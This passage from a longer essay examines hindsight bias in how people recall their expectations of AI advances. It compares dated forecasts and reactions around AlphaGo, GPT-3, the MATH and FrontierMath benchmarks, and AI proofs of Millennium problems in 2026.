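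Even so, the results suggest that a survey about AI that asked only "Did you see the olympiad medal coming?" could miss hindsight bias in people who had badly misremembered their own forecasts. The pandemic also hurt almost everyone, which may have given people a reason, absent for many AI results, to call it unforeseeable.

### Wikipedia before and after an event

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so researchers can see how an account changed once its writers knew the outcome. *Hätte die Geschichte auch anders verlaufen können?* ("Could history have gone differently?"), by von der Beck, Oeberst and colleagues, compared three versions of articles from the German Wikipedia: the last one before an event, the first one after it and one from eight weeks later. Few events have an article before they happen, so the researchers used articles on closely related topics, such as the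 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

Their first study covered 17 events. Two raters judged how strongly each version suggested that the event would happen. The eight-week versions suggested it more strongly on average, although there was no difference for 6 events. The versions from just after an event scored no higher than those from before it. Many only added a short notice that the event had occurred, without explaining it. This fits Pezzo's view that a surprising outcome comes to seem predictable when people manage to explain it.

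Before the 2011 disaster, Wikipedia's Fukushima article had two main sections, on accidents and reactor data. Eight weeks afterwards, it also had sections on the risks of that type of plant, design faults, poor protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and concealed incidents. Much of this was public knowledge before the disaster but missing from the article. Such additions can comply with Wikipedia's rules on neutral wording and reliable sources. Across all the articles in the study, the researchers found only one phrase that openly expressed hindsight.

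An article about a wrecked nuclear plant should explain why the plant failed, and the ratings can't fully separate a good explanation from a biased one. Any bias comes from writers including the facts that pointed to disaster and leaving out those that pointed the other way. The raters based their impression partly on such omissions.

A second study used ten raters and 30 events, five from each of six categories. Only the articles on disasters came to suggest the outcome more strongly. Those on elections, sport, official decisions, personal decisions and scientific discoveries did not change in this way. The raters' own hindsight probably didn't cause the result, because the result was the same for obscure events, where raters judged the earliest version of the article before learning the outcome.

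Scientific discoveries, which included the evidence for the Higgs boson, are the category most like AI advances. The lack of bias in articles about them is a reason not to assume that written accounts of AI are biased, though five events are too few to rule out a modest effect. Von der Beck and colleagues think disasters differ because they are sudden and harmful, so people badly want an explanation. If so, an AI result that came as a shock might lead to biased articles where an expected one would not, but this would need to be tested.

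Researchers later surveyed people before and after a state election, and had others rate the versions of the Wikipedia article from the same times. They found hindsight bias in the survey answers but not in the article.

### From writers to readers

The Wikipedia comparisons cannot show whether the articles' writers were biased. In *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) tested this by giving 176 people eleven invented news items about a dam in Spain. Some also learned that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote an encyclopedia article about the dam under Wikipedia's guidelines, alone or with others. Raters who did not know which writers had heard of the collapse judged how strongly each article suggested a disaster. On a scale of one to five, articles by informed writers averaged 2.49 and the others 1.92. Writers who thought the collapse more likely and more inevitable also wrote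 more suggestive articles. Working together made no difference to the slant.

In another experiment, 135 people read about a Russian hydroelectric station. Some also learned of an accident there, and some of those read the Wikipedia article written after it. The accident seemed more inevitable to people who read the article than to those who only learned that it had happened (d = 0.62). The differences in how likely and how foreseeable it seemed were not statistically significant.

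Von der Beck then tested 446 people in six countries on the Fukushima disaster, which had received worldwide coverage. People who read the post-disaster version of the article rated the disaster 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale than people who read the pre-disaster version. They also rated it slightly more foreseeable, but this time no more inevitable. When von der Beck repeated the experiment with 144 people, which version they read affected Americans but not Vietnamese readers.

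The results are uneven, and part of the effect may not be an error. Readers of the later Fukushima article learned facts about the plant's faults, which gave them good reason to rate an accident as more likely.

Journalism may have similar effects. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators searched 50 news articles on subjects such as climate change and the war in Ukraine for wording that could trigger various biases. They found triggers for hindsight bias in 11 of the articles. The annotators agreed fairly well on which articles contained such wording but poorly on which passages it was in. Nobody tested whether the passages affected readers.

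### How to test people's memory of their AI forecasts

Political forecasts, pandemic estimates and articles about disasters are only indirect evidence about AI. A direct test would apply the memory design to people who put dated probabilities on AI milestones. Organizers of forecasting panels already have such numbers. They could ask everyone who took part, including those whose forecasts were poor, to recall their numbers without looking them up. They could also ask how surprised participants had been by each result, and how foreseeable and inevitable it now seemed.

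The panels would need the control questions that the pandemic study lost. Suppose Joan, who gave the olympiad medal a 5% chance and remembers giving it 20%, also gave 5% to a milestone whose deadline has not yet passed, and remembers 9%. Forgetting alone might then account for 4 points of her 15-point shift on the medal. The other 11 could come from knowing the outcome.

Subtracting those 4 points could understate the bias, because general news of AI progress may also have led Joan to remember the unresolved forecast as higher than it was. The panels should therefore also include unresolved questions on subjects unrelated to AI.

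Researchers should also ask about AI milestones that people expected but that did not arrive on time. If hindsight bias is at work, people should remember giving those milestones lower probabilities than they did. If they remember giving higher probabilities for every milestone, whether or not it arrived on time, the likelier cause is a general belief that AI is advancing quickly.

Giroux and colleagues calculated that 52 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a shift of 0.2 would require about 200 people. Many would not reply, and those embarrassed by their forecasts might be the least willing, so the panels should compare the original forecasts of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

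If 200 or more forecasters remembered their forecasts for resolved questions as accurately as those for control questions, that would be strong evidence against any sizeable memory distortion in this group. If the forecasters who now say they expected an advance had given it a high probability at the time, their claim would be true. Even forecasters who remembered accurately might have come to see the advance as more inevitable. To test this, panels would have to ask how inevitable a milestone seems before anyone knows whether it will be reached, and they could start with the forecasts they are collecting now.

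## What people expected before AlphaGo and GPT-3

Until someone gives AI forecasters such a memory test, the best way to check someone's claim that they expected an advance is to read dated statements, forecasts and survey answers from before the outcome, and reactions written at the time. A good deal of this material exists for two advances. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluently on almost any subject.

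### Why Go was hard for computers

A chess program searches through sequences of possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto explained in *Go-bot, go* (2014) why this method failed for Go. A chess player chooses among roughly 40 moves at each turn in a game of about 50 moves, while a Go player can have more than 250 to choose from in a game of about 350. Scoring was an even bigger problem. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces, but the worth of a Go stone depends on all the other stones and on which of them will survive.

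From about 2005, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games from a position and counts how often each side wins, instead of scoring the position directly. In 2009 one of these programs, Fuego, beat a top professional on a small board. Another, Crazy Stone, beat a top professional on the full-sized board after receiving a four-stone head start, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

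### Estimates from before January 2016

In 2014, people who followed computer Go disagreed about when a program would beat the best human players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired that it might take ten years, but said he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. Jonathan Schaeffer was more optimistic. He found it plausible that a computer would beat the grand masters soon, according to a note in the online version of his IEEE Spectrum article, *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* Ten years earlier, he had thought it wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

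Schaeffer was right about the timing, but he and his co-authors expected the win to come from improving random search with "a dash of knowledge". AlphaGo kept the search and added the scoring they had recommended skipping. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described one neural network that proposed moves and another that judged positions. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself.

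The earliest numerical forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) asked the site's users *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, and 131 answered. In late January, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. The users' estimate was 30% before the announcement and rose to 90% after it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), though others who have looked at the same curve put the starting point nearer 20%. The match had taken place in October, so the forecasters had given a low probability to something a program could already do.

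The question covered only 2016, so even an estimate of 20% doesn't mean they thought the feat was far off. Someone who confidently expected a win in 2018 should also have given a low number.

After AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues wrote in their abstract that people had thought the feat "at least a decade away". CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game* reported that experts had predicted a decade and that the Go community had expected to wait "a few generations". An official of the Korean Go association called the defeat "truly shocking". These accounts were written after the result, and DeepMind had an interest in making the win look as if it had been far off. Coulom and Bostrom show that people did make the ten-year estimate beforehand, but Schaeffer shows that not every expert shared it.

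### The match against Lee Sedol

Lee expected to win. *Game over?* (2016) reported that in January he called AlphaGo "surprisingly strong" but was confident he could beat it "at least this time". By late February he was predicting 5–0, or 4–1 at worst, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* (2016). He also told reporters that in a year or two the result would be "really hard to guess". On 8 March, the day before the first game, he said he might lose one game through human error, according to Yoon's *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.* (2016). Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, had also predicted a human win by 5–0 or 4–1.

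The professionals had evidence for this view, because DeepMind had published AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui. After studying the games, they agreed that a top player would have beaten the October version of AlphaGo, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016). They may have been right about that version, but they couldn't tell from the games how much the program would improve in the five months before it played Lee.

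Amateurs leaned the same way. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll on a Go players' forum, 80 of 113 voters picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo and 10 thought it too close to call. The votes are undated, but in the accompanying discussion on 30 January, one member estimated how fast the program had improved over the previous year. If it kept that pace, he wrote, it would beat Lee 5–0, and if it levelled off he would still bet on it to win 3–2. Another member replied that nobody knew how much of the apparent improvement came from Google's using more computers.

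General forecasters gave AlphaGo better odds than Go players did. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters. On the day before the match, their combined estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was 65%, and the estimate on Metaculus was 64%. Both had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open now lists a final forecast of 98%, but the question closed after AlphaGo had won the first two games, so that figure mostly reflects those wins.

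Individual forecasts also varied widely around the average. One forecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 5% chance and ranked this among the five he was surest of, out of about fifty forecasts. He reasoned that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, and that AlphaGo would not improve enough by March. Someone who now says they expected AlphaGo to beat Lee may well be telling the truth, particularly if they were a forecaster and not a Go professional, but a claim to have already expected it in 2014 is much less likely to be true.

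AlphaGo won the first two games. In the second, it made several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's diary of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The best remembered is move 37, a stone placed further from the edge than professionals would normally play at that stage. Lynn, a scholar of Korea writing between the second and third games, reported that Lee was "nearly speechless" and that Japan's top player, Iyama Yūta, called the results "frightening". Ke Jie, the best human player, now gave himself a 60 to 70% chance of beating AlphaGo, so he still expected to win.

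Forecasters changed their minds further than Ke did. After two games, 73 people answering Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one more. That implies about a 9% chance per game, if the games were independent and equally hard. Before the match, forecasters had given AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning it, which implies about a 42% chance for Lee in each game under the same assumption. The assumption is crude, because forecasters were still learning how strong AlphaGo was, but the drop shows how much they had learned from two games.

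Lee won the fourth game and lost the match 4–1. Afterwards he said that AlphaGo was still at a level humans could challenge, as *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016) reported. Three days later, the computer scientist Michael Littman called the win impressive but "relatively narrow" in a Scientific American article, *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016). Someone could hold that view of what the win meant and still have been astonished by the score.

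### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

According to *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued after the match that AlphaGo was not much of a surprise given the growth in hardware, data and effort. Because he argued this afterward, it isn't evidence of what he expected beforehand, but the trend in Go programs was on record before the match.

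Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued over that trend in 2021, in a discussion of how suddenly AI might advance. Paul Christiano, who expects fairly smooth progress, said that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is the gap in strength between neighbouring amateur ranks. He put the best programs of 2012 at amateur rank four or five. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and the best humans were one or two stones beyond that. On those figures, programs following the old trend would have matched the top humans between about 2017 and 2019, one to three years after AlphaGo did.

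Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, suspected that someone had searched the past for a measure "that made things look predictable again". He thought the leap from strong amateur to top professional in four years was enormous, whatever the number of stones. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, and that he was also using "stone" as shorthand for a fixed difference in Elo, the rating system for chess and Go players.

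This reply addresses the charge that Christiano drew the line afterwards, but not every choice involved in reading it. In 2014, Bostrom used nearly the same rate of progress but got a date in the 2020s, because he assumed a larger gap between programs and the champion. The data were also poor. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the programs on its graph ran on very different machines, from two-core laptops at an event in 2014 to 1,202 processors for AlphaGo in October 2015.

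Christiano also conceded that progress after the first win was much faster than the earlier trend. DeepMind kept improving the program, and by its ratings a later version was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five. After allowing for hardware and inflated ratings, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the trend. The case for steady progress is therefore fairly good for the date of the first win but poor for the later improvement.

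### What was new about GPT-3

Developers of earlier language systems usually trained a model on a large body of text, then trained it again on examples of the one task they wanted it to do, a step called fine-tuning. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without the second step, as Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* explained in August 2020. A user typed an instruction or a few examples, and the model continued the text. It produced poems, press releases, working code and news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before.

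GPT-3 had no scheduled match like AlphaGo's, so forecasters had no obvious question to answer in advance. The record therefore consists mostly of reactions, which varied widely within a few weeks. MIT Technology Review called the model "shockingly good—and completely mindless", as Zimmermann quoted in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, her introduction to a symposium of nine philosophers on the website Daily Nous that July. One of the nine, David Chalmers, ranked GPT-3 among the most interesting and important AI systems yet made, though he saw no major new technology in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same month that the hype was "way too much" and that the model sometimes made very silly mistakes.

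The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were harsher, arguing in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the model had no idea what it was talking about. They based this on 157 tests of everyday reasoning, which they published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests, most of them at two different settings. Critics objected that the format was unfair because GPT-3 was built to continue a passage, and a story that ends in a puzzle can plausibly continue without the solution.

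The education researcher Stephen Downes replied that the article told readers what they already knew, since nobody was claiming that GPT-3 had completed AI. He thought GPT-3's mistakes were mistakes of language and expected ten times more data to address them. Both he and the two critics were unimpressed in August 2020, but they expected different things from the next model, a difference that would be lost in a record of only who was dismissive.

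### Claims about what language models could not do

Critics in 2020 mostly described what GPT-3 did, and their remarks are easy to misquote as forecasts. For example, "GPT-3 has no idea what it's talking about" is a claim about one model, and retelling it as "language models will never understand anything" attributes to them a stronger claim than they made. Some critics did make broader claims, and some of those can be compared with what happened.

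Chalmers wrote that there were "surely many principled limitations on what language models can do", as Downes quoted him, and gave perception and action as examples. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could take images as input, and later models also operate computers. Whether this refutes Chalmers depends on what counts as a language model, because developers trained these models on more than text. *Regarding GPT-3's faculties*, a blog post from 24 July 2020, listed things the model lacked, including senses and any record of where its knowledge came from. Later systems can search the web and cite what they find, but those citations aren't a record of where the model's knowledge from training came from.

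Some failures disappeared quickly. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 about a meaningless statistical link involving Donald Trump's tweets. The model had earlier invented stories about corn, krill and North Korean mobile phones. By March 2022 it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The model may have improved generally, or, as the title suggests, OpenAI may have corrected its answers to the kinds of question that had embarrassed the company.

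Davis made the clearest failed prediction, which concerned the models just before GPT-3. He had helped to design the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Guessing scores 50%. In *What has surprised me in computer technology*, Davis (2022) recalled that up to May 2019 he had been "loudly assuring everyone" that the challenge was safe until researchers went back to programming knowledge into machines. Then he learned by email that a language model had scored 75%, and he jumped out of his seat. By 2022 the best systems scored over 90%.

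Davis wrote this essay because friends had accused him of hindsight, saying that anyone in 1980 or 1990 would have been flabbergasted by GPT-3. He replied that his younger self would have been impressed, but that a fair demonstration would have included the odd failures, which would have shown how far there was still to go. As evidence that he doesn't simply forget his surprises, he listed many things that still surprised him, including web search, Wikipedia and IBM's Watson winning the quiz show Jeopardy, which he would have bet against at long odds in 2010.

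The list makes it less likely that he habitually rewrites the past, though it can't confirm what he would have thought of GPT-3. His best point is that his main surprise came earlier. He had not anticipated that learning from masses of text would beat hand-built reasoning, a shift he dates to the 1990s, and he still found it counterintuitive. Once he had absorbed that, most later successes surprised him little. Someone can therefore be honestly unsurprised by GPT-3 because an earlier shock had already changed their expectations.

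### How much each kind of record proves

A numerical forecast is the strongest evidence if it was made before the outcome and had resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. It shows how strongly someone expected a result, and a panel's average includes people whom nobody later quotes. But the 98% forecast for AlphaGo came too late to show what people expected of the match, and the 20 or 30% forecast from December 2015 covered only a single year.

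Lee Sedol's prediction that he would win 5–0 was specific and has a known date, but as a champion about to play a million-dollar match, he had reasons to sound confident. Polls show how many people expected each side to win, but not how confident they were, since a voter who gave Lee a 55% chance would have picked the same side as one who gave him 99%.

Single quotations are weaker evidence of expert expectations than they seem, because whoever retells the story picks them. A writer can quote Coulom to make AlphaGo seem surprising, or Schaeffer from the same year to make it seem routine. Both quotations are genuine, but neither shows how many experts agreed. Quoted reactions have the same problem, and they also leave out the earlier estimate. "Shockingly good" shows that a journalist was impressed by GPT-3, but not how likely the journalist would have considered it in 2019.

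Recollections are the weakest evidence of what people expected, and they can err in either direction. In a 2021 online debate, one participant recalled that superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. Others found public forecasts of 65% and 64%. He replied that he had meant superforecasters specifically, whom those averages don't separate out. He may instead have been remembering the Metaculus question from December. If his memory was wrong, it made AlphaGo's win seem more surprising than it had been, which is the opposite of hindsight bias and suited his argument.

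When someone says that an advance was always to be expected, they may mean that it was possible, that it would happen when it did, or that it would come from the method that produced it. Even a good record of earlier forecasts can test that claim only if the forecasts were about the same thing. Before the match, Lee thought a machine might be his equal within a year or two, so the timing left him speechless in March. In 2016 he could truthfully have said that he had thought the advance possible, but not that he had expected it when it came. Schaeffer had doubted in 2004 that he would live to see it at all. Davis had thought the Winograd challenge safe from one particular method.

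## What people expected of AI in mathematics

Forecasters have left a better numerical record of their expectations for mathematics than for Go or language models. A mathematics test yields a score, so people can predict what score AI will reach by a given date. Since 2021 several groups have done so, first for school competition problems and later for problems that no mathematician had solved.

### From 7% to 50% on school competition problems

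*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. The best language model tested got 6.9% right. For comparison, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

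Making models bigger hardly helped. GPT-3 scored 5.2%, less than a version of GPT-2 that had under a hundredth as many parameters but extra training in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that real progress would probably require new algorithms. That March, Jack Clark (2021) called the benchmark "unbeatable" in the headline of *Import AI 240*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, and wrote that "we're a long, long way from solving it".

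In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. They also predicted 52% by 2025, which astonished Steinhardt. He wrote that he was not sure the top end of his own range "would have included 50%".

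The best score reached 50.3% on 29 June 2022, one day before the first forecast's deadline. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported this result for Minerva, a Google model.

Part of that jump had already happened, but no one had published it. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested a publicly available OpenAI model, and it scored 19.1%, well above the Hypermind forecast. The rest came from changes in how Minerva was trained and how it answered. Minerva began as PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and research papers raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model solve each problem 64 times and keeping its most common answer raised it to 50.3%.

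These figures partly vindicate Hendrycks and colleagues, who had said that size alone would not be enough. PaLM had three times GPT-3's parameters and still scored under 9%. But better methods arrived within about fifteen months, including one they had already tried. In 2021, models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering, but Minerva did so for every problem. Clark's unconditional remark was wrong, but anyone who now quotes the 10³⁵ figure as a failed prediction is leaving out its condition that only the size of the models changed.

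Carelessness may not fully explain the Hypermind forecasts, although the prizes were small and the website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Steinhardt also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, and it put the chance of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about one in four.

In July 2022, Steinhardt then made his own forecast of the best score for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the actual score was 69.6%, slightly below his middle estimate. The score kept rising after that. Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* by 2025, and the answer was 94.8%.

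### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI risk with the institute, reports that participants worked through four stages, in which they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

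Most of the questions concerned catastrophes later this century, but some had answers within three years. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. The imaginary forecaster Joan's estimate of 5% lies between the two. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, at the last Olympiad before the deadline. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who argued about the trend in Go, also had a bet on whether AI would reach Olympiad gold.

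Superforecasters and experts both made better forecasts for the MATH benchmark, but they still underestimated how well AI systems would do. Superforecasters gave the result that AI systems achieved a 9.3% probability, and experts gave it 21.4%.

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But the superforecasters' errors on AI were all underestimates. They gave the four AI results that the institute highlighted an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Their early forecasts for MATH were especially low. In the first stage, at about the time that Minerva scored 50.3%, they were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Steinhardt thinks that they had failed to anticipate Minerva, and that the experts may have looked better partly because they heard about it in time.

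At least one tournament participant learned from the earlier miss. Steinhardt quotes a note that cited his Hypermind contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about new technology therefore can't explain their low forecasts for AI.

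The experts' 8.6% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expected. Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's questions on AI catastrophe. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the full report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who took AI more seriously than their colleagues may therefore have been more likely to take part and to stay.

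The participants wrote down their reasons as well as their numbers, so a memory test could ask them to recall both. If someone remembered arguing in 2022 that better training methods would soon solve olympiad problems, but their notes contained no such argument, they would have formed that explanation after learning the result.

### Forecasts of research mathematics

Forecasters often used the Millennium Prize Problems as a test of whether AI could do original mathematics of the highest importance. Unlike olympiad problems, these seven problems had no known answers when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had since solved only one.

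In late 2024, few people expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem soon. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. In November 2024, the median of 73 forecasts was 1%. The forecasters were right to give a low number, because no AI system solved one of the problems in that time.

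In a survey a month later, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how earlier surveys in the series produced such dates. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The median is the year, here 2054, in which the combined curve reaches 50%. It does not mean the researchers expected AI to fail until then, and many of them presumably gave some chance to a much earlier date.

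Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. This may be nearly the same forecast as the researchers' median of 2054, though it sounds far bolder. If the chance is equal in every year, 50% over thirty years is about 2.3% a year, or 7% by the end of 2027. But the researchers probably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make their figure for 2027 lower than Todd's.

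*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), published in November, was more optimistic. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the top quarter giving 81% and the bottom quarter 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Spread evenly over fifteen years, 60% comes to about 6% a year, or 12% by the end of 2027. The panel consisted of different people from the earlier survey, and its question also counted help given to human mathematicians, so the higher forecast doesn't show that experts became more optimistic after the Olympiad medal, which came between the survey and the report.

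Some people did expect a result soon. In January 2025, the chief executive of DeepMind said his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, and mentioned a timeframe of a year or a year and a half. Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited this statement. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also predicted such a breakthrough, according to Todd. Gary Marcus, the critic of GPT-3, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

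Todd also forecast scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. After joining the expert panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

### The proofs of late 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, the equations stop giving sensible values. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in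 which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI model had produced, provided it survived further scrutiny.

OpenAI used up to 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, which worked together for about 88 hours. Further results followed quickly, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

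On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

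The table compares the main forecasts with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Mid-2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MATH score of 52% by June 2025 | 94.8% by January 2025 |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Best MATH score a little above 70% by June 2023 | 69.6% |
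| June–October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters and experts | 9.3% and 21.4% chance of the MATH score reached in 2024 | It happened |
| June–October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters and experts | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 |
| November 2024 | 73 Metaculus users | 1% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | It did not happen |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | 50% chance of solving a problem such as a Millennium problem by about 2054 | September 2026 |
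| After joining the panel in August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Before the proof | Todd | 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| November 2025 | Median expert on the panel | 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps, by 2040 | September 2026 |

Most of these forecasts were too slow, but the rows of the table are not all independent tests, because the Navier–Stokes proof alone decided three of them. If some accident had delayed that proof and the later ones by two years, Todd's 7% would have looked sensible. The scores on MATH and FrontierMath are better evidence that people underestimated the pace, because each score covers many problems.

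Whether a forecast has come true also depends on its resolution criteria. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that the AI operate independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, its median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The Riemann proof might not qualify even after journal publication, because Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof easily qualifies under the expert panel's wording, which counts substantial help from AI.

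### Checking reactions against earlier forecasts

The reader who called the Olympiad medal "the performance I would have expected" left no known forecast from before July 2025, so we can't conclude anything about that reader. The best MATH score was already above 90% by then, so a sensible person could well have expected a medal that summer, even if the same person might have thought it absurd in 2021.

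Epoch AI's argument that the medal was unremarkable concerned how hard the contest's problems were, not what anyone had predicted. In October 2025, Epoch AI published an article, included in its *AI in math*, headed "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". Eleven months later, the best score was 94%. The headline described only the models of the day, as did most criticism of GPT-3 in 2020, so the later score does not make it a failed forecast.

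Others decided afterwards that a test had been easier than people thought. One reader of Planned Obsolescence's 2023 review of the MATH results commented that the benchmark's difficulty had been "somewhat exaggerated". He looked at the problems and found that many needed only routine methods, and he suggested that the students had scored poorly because they had too little time. The objection is reasonable, because 20 problems in an hour leaves three minutes for each. But anyone could have downloaded the problems and raised it in 2021, before models did well. The comment doesn't show what he had expected at that time.

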